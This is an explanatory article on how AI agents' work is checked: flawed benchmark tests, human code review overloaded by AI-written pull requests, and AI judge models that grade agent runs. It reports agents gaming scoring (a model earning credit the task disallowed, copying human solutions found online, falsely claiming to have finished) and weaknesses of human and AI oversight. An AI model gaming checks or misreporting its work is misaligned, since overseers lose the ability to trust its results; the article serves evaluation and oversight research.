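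These flaws survived even though three experts had reviewed each candidate problem. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove bad problems from an older benchmark. A test suite can itself contain mistakes, and a mistake in it affects every solution checked with it.

When a test fails, someone still has to determine whether the code or the test is wrong. Hu, Shukla and Huang found in *Verifying the Verifiers* that people who examined failed coding runs agreed on this almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93. The best AI judge, which could run the code and the tests itself, reached 0.83. Weaker models tended to blame the test too often and produced plausible excuses for the agent. If the owner asks a model why her program failed, she has reason to be a little suspicious of advice to change the test.

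Some models passed the flawed problems anyway, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests require the `edit_only` option in the web framework Django, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The passing result didn't show where the answer had come from, but the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the option from a later version of Django. OpenAI found signs that all the leading models it examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions.

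### One model, three time horizons

The same difficulty affected METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR scores its tasks with software, and in some runs GPT-5.6 Sol got credit in a way the task didn't allow instead of doing the work. METR detected this kind of cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness.

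The 50% time horizon therefore depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of runs that cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

For example, suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, failing four and cheating on three. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 30%, leaving them out gives 43%, and counting them as successes gives 60%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide.

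Counting the runs as failures is reasonable for an owner who needs the work done, because she didn't get it. But the agent might have managed some of those tasks honestly if it had tried, so the 11.3-hour figure may understate its ability. Counting them as successes treats an unearned pass as proof that the agent can do the work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its competitors partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the general trend.

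The lowest figure also assumes that METR found all the cheating. A cheated pass can get the same score as an honest one, so someone has to check how the agent reached the result, and any cheated run they miss counts as a success. METR had the same problem on a smaller scale in its 2025 study. It checked the passing runs by hand, discovered that the agent had several times found the human developer's solution online, and excluded those runs.

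The owner would normally open the trajectory only when her invoice program fails a test. These results are a reason to read some of the passing runs too, especially when the agent passes something she expected to be too hard for it. Reading them adds a process check to an outcome check that was supposed to take almost no effort, and unlike the tests, the reading takes longer when the run is longer.

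## Human review when AI doubles the amount of code

Most software companies rely on developers to read each other's code. A developer who has finished a change opens a pull request, which shows the change line by line and proposes adding it to the shared code. Another developer comments on it, asks for corrections or approves it, and then someone merges it. Automated tests run as quickly on an agent's code as on a person's, but reviewers still read at human speed. When agents write the changes, the number of pull requests can grow much faster than the number of people who can read them.

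### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper doesn't name, supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

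In the first four months of 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

To separate AI's effect from that of other changes at the company, the researchers compared each developer's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They could do this because developers had started using AI in different months. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while a colleague who doesn't use it goes from 20 to 22. Their output grew by factors of 1.5 and 1.1, so AI's estimated effect is a factor of 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36.

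By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with use. The researchers' main estimate is that it had reached 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from a trend that all developers shared, which AI may also have partly caused. Two stricter methods put the average gain since adoption at only 14% and 18%, and the 18% figure could be due to chance. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so He and colleagues are surer of the direction of the effect than of its size.

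They judge their results to be an upper bound for the industry because the company put no limit on spending for AI tools, had many new projects and pushed hard for adoption. The gain in output is likely to be smaller elsewhere. Even within this company, it was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could have been chance. The bound applies only to output, however, and a company with fewer reviewers could gain less and still have more trouble checking the work.

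### What happened to the reviewers

The company also had more active developers by 2026, so the total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. About half of all pull requests got a silent approval, where a person approved them without writing anything, and this share hardly changed. But the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

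Percentages of a growing total are easy to misread, so it helps to turn them into counts. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 in April 2026:

| What people did | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the change and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Didn't review it | 11 | 99 |

These counts are approximate, but they show that people commented on more changes than before. The total number of changes grew much faster, so nine times as many had no human review. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

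A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, and the company's records can't show how closely anyone read. Still, if people were reading as closely as before, twice as many changes, and longer ones, should have led to more comments per reviewer, unless AI wrote cleaner code than the developers had or the AI reviewers had already pointed out the faults.

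Individual AI-written pull requests got at least as much attention as others. He et al. compared them with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge, but that includes time spent waiting in a queue, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend 20% longer reading.

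The human review queue was slow across the company. Before the rise in volume, 90% of pull requests with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same measure peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell because more of them skipped the queue.

Public projects show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a fairly small number of prolific people probably account for it.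 Among the heaviest automators, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so some of these people were already working with little review.

### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

Developers can undo a merged change that causes trouble by opening another pull request, called a revert. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, whereas one would expect more of them if lighter review had let many more bad changes through. The share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91% to 85%, although this is weak evidence about quality when the reviewers who decide on merging have become less strict.

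Developers revert a bad change only after noticing the fault. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes are bad, and developers notice and revert half of them. That makes ten reverts and leaves ten bad changes in the program. If 40 are bad and developers notice and revert a quarter, there are still ten reverts, but 30 bad changes remain. Having fewer people read the code could plausibly let more faults in and leave more of them unnoticed.

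Growth also makes the revert rate look lower than it is. The company's pull requests increased by about 9% a month. If a fault takes two months to surface, its revert is counted among 19% more pull requests than there were when the fault went in, which lowers the measured rate by about 16%.

Developers often repair a fault instead of undoing the whole change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. So they looked at what developers did in the week or two after merging their own changes. After an AI-written change, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin, so they were probably just busier. The check is sensible, but it misses faults that take longer to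 appear and fixes by other people.

Some problems never lead to a revert or a quick fix. The project maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, some because they were badly written. If a company approves badly written code, the code will usually stay in the program and slow down later work.

He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality. That seems right. Human review may also have caught few serious faults in the first place, or the AI reviewers may catch them just as well. To find out, the company could have its best reviewers fully review a random sample of merged changes, including ones that nobody had read. Doing the same with changes from 2024 would show whether the share of bad ones had risen.

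### From more code to more software

Over the same period, far more developers were writing much more code without releasing much more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

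They estimated the combined effect of three kinds of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose 180% and releases rose 30%, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because the researchers couldn't measure how agents that work alone affect releases. Excluding those agents, the rise in commits is about 140%, still much larger than the rise in releases.

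Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. In their model, software passes through a series of stages, and each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and the human effort at the next stays the same, then

gain at the next stage = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ is −3. Doubling the amount of code then raises the next stage's output by about 43%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 59%.

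The researchers say the model is very simplified. "Human effort" covers everything people do between writing a line and publishing a program, not just review. The steepest fall in the table, from 17.3 to 2.8, comes before there is a pull request for a colleague to review. Part of that fall may come from AI writing more lines to do the same job, and part from the programmer's own testing and tidying.

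Review by colleagues can affect output only from the pull request onwards, where the multiple drops from 2.5 to 1.3. At the company that set out to double its output, the share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%. If the GitHub developers saw the same decline, their merged pull requests would still have risen to about 2.3 times the earlier number, so rejected changes would explain only a small part of the drop to 1.3. This comparison is rough because the two groups differ. Many GitHub projects also have only one developer, with nobody else to review the code.

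The rest has more ordinary explanations. A team that publishes a new version on the first of each month will make twelve releases a year however much code it writes, so extra code only makes each release larger. Someone also has to decide what to build, and a lot of code on GitHub was never meant for release.

Demand seems to limit the benefit too. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any. On Apple's App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. These apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

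So review probably accounts for a fairly small part of the difference between 180% and 30%. A team might still hold back a release because nobody has had time to check it, and these data wouldn't show that. But the company with the doubling target dealt with its overloaded reviewers mainly by reviewing less. When organisations respond this way, a shortage of reviewers hardly slows output, but people read a smaller share of the code.

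### What checking costs the author

The person who prompts the AI has to check its work before a colleague sees it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that measured how long this kind of work takes. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw with even odds decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

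The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

When they could use AI, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of checking and cleanup. That is more than half of the extra time, but checking alone doesn't explain the slowdown, because AI also shortened some activities, such as writing code, and added others, such as prompting and waiting. The trial didn't count any time that other people spent reviewing the finished changes.

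These results are now mostly out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable because 30–50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it can't tell from the trial by how much.

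In the first trial, experienced developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 39 percentage points, even though they had just done the work. A company that asks its staff how much time AI saves them, once checking is counted, should expect similarly inaccurate answers.

### Why people are poor at checking long work

More reviewers would help only if each could catch most of the faults. One difficulty is that it is hard for a reviewer to know when to stop. A test suite finishes, but someone who has read a change for half an hour and found nothing can't tell whether the code is good or they missed a fault. The experts who vetted the problems in SWE-bench Verified presumably thought they were done, but OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in dozens of those problems.

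Finding faults is even harder when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, partly because they gave up sooner on each image.

Reading code isn't the same as searching an image, but a reviewer whose last fifty pull requests were fine could easily start missing a larger share of mistakes too. Better agents can still leave fewer mistakes unfound in total, because they make fewer. In 1,000 images, missing 7% of 500 tools leaves 35 unfound, while missing 30% of ten tools leaves three. But a reviewer's record from a time of frequent mistakes overstates the share they will catch once mistakes are rare.

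AI output is also easy to read, and people tend to believe what they can read easily. Reber and Schwarz tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999) by showing people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often. The study did not test code, but tidy formatting and confident comments may well make a wrong function seem correct in a similar way.

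In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish looked at accidents in highly automated systems, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, and found that blame tended to fall on the human operators nearest to the failure, even where they had little control over the system. A reviewer with twice the usual number of pull requests is in a similar position, because their name is on the approval but they didn't choose how many changes would arrive or how long each would be. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go in without human review, which would at least make that choice the company's.

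### Saying yes to an agent

Many people now review an agent's work as it happens, because the agent asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would have the same rate if 93% of the requests were harmless.

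But approving requests could become a habit. Suppose the owner's agent asks before opening each of her 1,200 invoices. By the time it asks to delete invoices it has marked as duplicates, she has clicked "yes" hundreds of times without ever having a reason to say no.

Experienced users often stop answering the requests one by one. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

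Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That could well be an improvement, since a person who intervenes in the right place does more good than one who clicks through every request. But the person has to notice trouble in time, and the terminal runs described earlier usually became unrecoverable within a step or two of the decisive error. Also, the people who reach 750 sessions are probably the ones for whom the agent worked well from the start.

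### Does checking become the scarce input?

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu expect this problem to spread well beyond software. Their argument, as Murray reports it, can be set out in four premises:

1. AI makes it cheap to produce work.
2. Checking the work takes human time and experience, which grow slowly.
3. People gain that experience in junior jobs, and AI is taking over junior work.
4. AI can't simply do the checking, because two systems with the same assumptions can make the same mistakes.

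If all four hold, the supply of trustworthy work depends on how much people can check, however much AI produces. The economists conclude that the most successful firms will be those that can vouch for their output and accept liability when it fails.

A small calculation shows how this would work. If a team produces A changes a week and has R hours for review, and each review takes V hours, then

checked changes per week = the smaller of A and R/V

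A team that has 20 hours for review and spends half an hour on each change can check 40 changes. If AI raises the team's output from 40 changes to 80, it can still check only 40, and the rest either wait or are merged unread.

The first premise is broadly true, though less so than it sounds. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, more than ten times the earlier cost but still small next to a developer's salary.

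The same company provides some support for the second premise, since volume there grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers. But the median reviewer commented on only about three pull requests a month, and most people could physically do more. The company had set a target for merged pull requests and apparently none for the depth of review, so its developers may have spent their time accordingly. Some of the scarcity could therefore come from what the company chose to reward.

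To support the third premise, the economists cite a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. This is a reason to worry about where future experts will come from, but it doesn't show that there are fewer competent checkers today. People may also learn to check by reviewing AI work, if someone corrects them when they miss something.

The main reply to the argument is that V can fall. In the example, the team could check all 80 changes if each review took 15 minutes. Bun's translation into Rust is an extreme case, because a test suite and a working original replaced most of a 2,000-hour reading job. MIT Sloan, summarising Demirer and colleagues' findings, similarly writes that the benefit of AI tools depends on whether they also ease the later stages of the work. The same change would shift the break-even checking time in favour of delegation.

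Smaller changes may also help. Suppose a change has 20 parts and a reviewer has to consider how each part might affect every other, which makes 190 pairs. If the programmer splits the same work into four changes of five parts, each change has ten pairs, for a total of 40. This is safe only if the parts in the other 150 pairs don't affect each other. If they do, four reviewers can each approve a sound piece of a program that doesn't work as a whole. At the company in the study, however, pull requests were getting longer.

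Most of the argument depends on the remaining premise, the fourth. If AI reviewers can find the faults that people would have found, R is no longer limited to human hours. The company was already relying on this when AI tools reviewed 84% of its pull requests, but we can't tell from its flat revert rate whether it was right to do so. An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, which is a serious worry, but two sessions of the same model don't always make the same mistakes. Bun's reviewing agents, for example, caught a memory fault that another agent had introduced.

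## AI models as judges of long agent runs

When people can't read everything an agent produces, they can use a judge model, an AI model that grades the work of another model or agent. It usually works from a rubric, a list of separate criteria such as "every invoice appears exactly once". A judge can read several hundred pages in minutes, so it could make process checks practical for work that nobody has time to read. How much this helps depends on how often the judge is right.

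Researchers first compared outcome and process checks in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues trained some models with feedback only on their final answers to school problems, and others with feedback on each step. Both groups got about the same share of answers right, but the models trained with feedback on steps less often reached right answers through wrong reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and found that graders trained on individual steps were better at picking out correct solutions than graders trained only on final answers.

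Unlike a step in a calculation, which a reader can judge from the text alone, an agent's step may change a file or a shopping basket, and the text doesn't show whether the change happened. AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 1,302 runs by web agents that experts labelled as successes or failures. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that no judge model reached a precision above 70% on the benchmark. This means that experts had labelled as failures at least three in ten of the runs each judge passed.

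### Writing a rubric and finding the evidence

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, a judge for agents that use websites by clicking and typing. Each trajectory contains the agent's actions, its comments and a series of screenshots. In one task, the agent had to find the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on certain dates, or report that there was no such flight.

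The verifier writes its rubric from the task alone, before it processes the run. For the flight task, it assigned two points for running the right search, seven for establishing whether direct flights existed, and four for reporting the seat price, which counts only if there is a flight. An earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in one step, and it tended to choose criteria that fit what the agent had done.

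Early rubrics also included criteria the user hadn't requested. For a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, one rubric awarded points for ticket information and web links. The agent got five points out of nine and failed. Without the three unrequested criteria, it would have got five out of six and passed. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement during development.

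Next, the verifier rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant for each. Older judges looked either at many screenshots together, where a detail can get lost, or only at the last ones, which may not show an early mistake. The new method takes more work. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 calls to a model, 47 of them to rate the screenshots.

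The verifier then scores the run against the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and comments and then with the selected screenshots. If the two conflict, the verifier goes by the screenshots. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page on its screen showed 2.8%. The verifier also checks for side effects that the rubric doesn't cover. For example, an agent that was only supposed to compare delivery times for a coolant sensor also put the sensor in the shopping basket.

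### Two verdicts on one run

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

process score = points earned / points available

The score counts only the criteria that apply. In the flight task, the agent earned 2 + 7 + 1 points out of 13, or 77%, just below the 80% needed to pass. If there had been no direct flight, the seat price would not have counted, and the agent would have scored 9 out of 9.

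The outcome verdict is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that does everything right but finds the product sold out can get a full process score and still fail on outcome.

The process score also penalises an early mistake only once. One agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. Scoring this way helps to locate the mistake, but it can make a ruined job look good. An agent that misread one supplier's date format and then matched a hundred invoices using that misreading might lose only a few points. The owner should start with the outcome verdict and use the process score to find out what went wrong.

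### How well the verifier agrees with people

If most runs fail, two judges who answer "fail" nearly every time will agree often without being any good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the study by Rosset and colleagues, two human annotators agreed on the outcome of 79.6% of runs. They would have agreed on about 52.6% by chance, given how often they answered yes and no, so kappa was (0.796 − 0.526)/(1 − 0.526), or 0.57.

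The researchers used two sets of runs. They labelled the 140 runs in the first set themselves and developed the verifier on them, so the second set is the better test. At least two outside annotators judged each of the 106 runs in the second set, first on their own and then again after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons.

| Who is compared | Kappa for outcome | Kappa for process |
|---|---|---|
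| Verifier and in-house labels | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Verifier and outside annotators, before they read its verdict | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Verifier and outside annotators, afterwards | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Two outside annotators, before | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Two outside annotators, afterwards | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Before annotators read its verdict, the verifier agreed with them much less than they agreed with each other (an outcome kappa of 0.39 against 0.57). Rosset and colleagues conclude that the two levels of agreement are about the same, but they cite an average kappa of 0.58 over three runs of the verifier, which uses the labels annotators gave after reading the verdict.

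The later labels may still be the better ones. Annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure after the verifier had pointed out a fault. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. It set all the filters correctly but chose a car that wasn't the cheapest on the screen, and an annotator had missed the mistake. But people also tend to defer to a confident explanation, and the experiment can't separate deference from real corrections. Showing annotators some wrong verdicts with plausible reasons would help separate them.

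People agreed less on process than on outcome because whether a step was reasonable is more a matter of opinion than whether the user got what they asked for. The pass mark adds to the disagreement, since scores of 78% and 82% are almost the same but fall on opposite sides of it. On average, two annotators' process scores for the same run were 21 points apart. The verifier also agreed with people less on process than on outcome, except when compared with the outside annotators' first labels.

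The paper emphasises that the verifier rarely passes a bad run. It passed 1% of the bad runs in the first set and 8% in the second. But the owner needs to know what share of the runs it passes are bad. In the second set, only about 18 of the 106 runs were good. The verifier passed about 12 of those and about seven of the 88 bad ones, so more than a third of the runs it passed were bad. With a better agent that produced 80 good runs out of 100, the same error rates would mean that only about 3% of the passed runs were bad.

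Human labels can be wrong too. One of the researchers' experts re-judged 30 randomly chosen AgentRewardBench runs that the agent had ended within its step limit and the benchmark's annotators had marked as successful, and considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. This check tested the benchmark's human labels, not the Universal Verifier's error rate. With so few runs, the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%, and the expert applied the researchers' own guidelines. But if a quarter of the "successes" are doubtful, a judge that rejects them will appear less accurate than it is.

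### Inspecting what the agent left behind

The Universal Verifier depends on screenshots saved during the run. In October 2026, researchers published three designs in which the judge itself looks for evidence.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that can open the files, databases and settings on the machine after the agent has finished. If the agent had to save a note, for example, the screen may show the text, but only the stored file shows that the agent saved it. The judge treats the agent's report of success as a claim to check. It counts a requirement as met only if it has found supporting evidence, and as unmet only if two separate checks refute it. If no requirement has clearly failed but at least one remains open, the judge abstains.

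The researchers tested VeriCUA on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard), and compared its verdicts with the benchmarks' official checks. The second and third columns cover all runs, with VeriCUA's abstentions counted as "fail".

| Tasks | Accuracy of a judge that sees the final screenshot | VeriCUA's accuracy | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on those runs |
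|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 78.4% | 90.5% | 82% | 95.1% |
| Desktop | 73.4% | 79.5% | 78% | 88.7% |
| Scientific software | 71.6% | 86.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

A person can use the judge's abstentions to decide which runs to read. VeriCUA abstained on 18% of the phone-task runs, and if a person judged those correctly, overall accuracy would rise to about 96%. VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the runs in which the agent falsely claimed to have finished.

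Sun and colleagues report that VeriCUA used 39,200 tokens and about a minute and a half to judge a phone task, compared with 16,200 tokens and a minute for a judge that writes one checking program per task. Recorded runs took more, at 345,000 tokens or more on one benchmark, about ten times what three simpler judges used combined. VeriCUA can't inspect the machine when it judges a recording, and if the evidence is insufficient, it falls back on its initial judgment instead of abstaining.

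The final state of a machine can look right when the work behind it is wrong. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, a judge that compares the final state with the trajectory. In one example, a personal assistant has to track a user's February spending and update a savings report. The saved report gives a plausible $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but Sauron finds in the trajectory that the account data listed $1,832.48.

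Sauron has to cite the exact place in the state or the trajectory for every claim it relies on. A separate step retrieves that passage and checks whether it supports the claim, and Sauron can base a verdict only on claims that pass. If Sauron runs out of budget, it marks the remaining criteria as unmet.

The researchers tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant runs in which people had judged 2,586 criteria. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of unmet criteria that a judge finds with the share of criteria it marks as unmet that really are. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron scored 0.96 and cost $297.69, or about $3 a run. Gandalf, a judge that can inspect the final state but not the trajectory, scored 0.92 and cost $388.25. A judge that read only the agent's reply scored 0.65 and cost $76.09.

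A high score per criterion doesn't mean that every run gets the right verdict. Sauron disagreed with people on 65 criteria, or 2.5%. With 26 criteria per run, and if disagreements were independent, only about half of the runs would have no disagreement at all:

0.975²⁶ ≈ 0.52

The disagreements probably cluster in certain runs, which would leave more runs without any. Most were also differences of interpretation, and in 48 of the 65 cases Sauron applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators did.

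In a second test, the researchers planted faults in some runs and kept matching clean versions. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Gandalf, given the full trajectory for this test, detected 74% and raised false alarms on 7%. It did especially badly when the agent's save command had no effect, flagging the clean versions slightly more often than the faulty ones. Sauron made no mistakes on these cases because it compared what the agent had tried to do with what had changed.

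Locating an error is harder. TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, contains 148 trajectories in which people marked 841 errors. On general research tasks, Sauron located 73% of the marked errors, and for 44% it also identified the right type. On coding tasks, these figures were 43% and 10%. Sauron cost $841, or almost $6 a trajectory, about twice as much as the other judges tested.

### Comparing ten attempts

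*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from ten attempts at the same task. The model that made the attempts also judges them, with access to the original files but not to a reference answer.

Suppose a model makes several attempts to find a company's revenue. Some attempts take 100 million from a draft report and another takes 120 million from the final one, but all give the figure in dollars. One part of VeriHarness examines where the attempts disagree, and chooses 120 million after checking the version history. Another part examines where they all agree, and finds that the currency should be euros. A fresh session of the model then combines the findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

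The two parts do different jobs because agreement between attempts is a poor sign of correctness. When ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

Across five benchmarks of office and coding work, VeriHarness raised the average score from 47.2 to 53.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 49.6 to 56.1 with Claude Opus 4.8. Majority voting among the ten attempts raised it by less than one point with either model. The attempts are the main expense. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or nearly $4 each, so ten attempts cost almost $40 before any verification.

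### What another round of review costs

Reviewing a single attempt several times is much cheaper. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents, using seven models. In the most cost-effective ones, a separate, cheap model acted as a critic that looked at the changes, ran its own tests and reported faults, and the agent then revised its work. One agent wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and said it was finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the network address, and the pattern missed it.

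On Terminal-Bench, a single critic's review added 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on average and raised the total cost by 13–25%. Asking agents to recheck their own work added at most 6.0 points, and the versions that told the agent its work had been rejected cost 60–76% more than no check. The researchers then added more rounds or more critics to one of the review designs:

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per trial | Cost per point added to a single review |
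|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 | – |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 | 7.6 cents |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 | 4.8 cents |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 | 4.8 cents |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 | 8.8 cents |

Going from one round to four adds 3.4 points and costs 30 cents more per trial. One point means one more solved task in a hundred trials, so each extra solved task costs about $8.80. Most of the gain comes from the second round. The third and fourth together add only half a point for 16 cents, or about $32 per extra solved task.

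Four critics are cheaper than four rounds because the agent gets all their comments together and revises once. The critics cost about 14 cents either way. The difference between 65.8% and 66.1% could easily be chance. More review can also do harm. A second round of review raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

These prices are small compared with the cost of a person's time. If four rounds brought the same 3.4-point gain on a task that takes a person eight hours, they would save about 16 minutes on average for 30 cents. But a third of the tasks still fail after four rounds, and the owner has to find out which ones because the review doesn't identify them.

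### Does the judge make the worker's mistakes?

Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that a judge built on the same model as the worker, or given the same information, may repeat the worker's mistakes.

Good evidence supports the objection. Zhang, Han and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model's errors correlate with those of a judge from the same family. Their own ten attempts used the same model and files, and a third of the values on which the attempts agreed were wrong. Choosing the best attempt gained only 0.6 points when all the attempts gave the same answer, compared with 6.1 when they differed. VeriHarness did look for shared errors, but in about 70% of those it missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result and the error came in a later step.

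VeriCUA's results support the view that fresh evidence matters more than using a different model as the judge. In its tests on live machines, the worker and the judge both used Gemini 3 Flash. When the judge could only inspect the screen on the phone tasks, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs, and its overall accuracy was 77.0%. When it could also read stored files and data, it reached a verdict on 82% of runs and its accuracy rose to 90.5%, without passing more bad runs. Repeating the check with the same kinds of evidence helped less. On a harder set of phone tasks, three combined passes agreed with the official result about 81% of the time, compared with about 84% when one of the three also looked at images.

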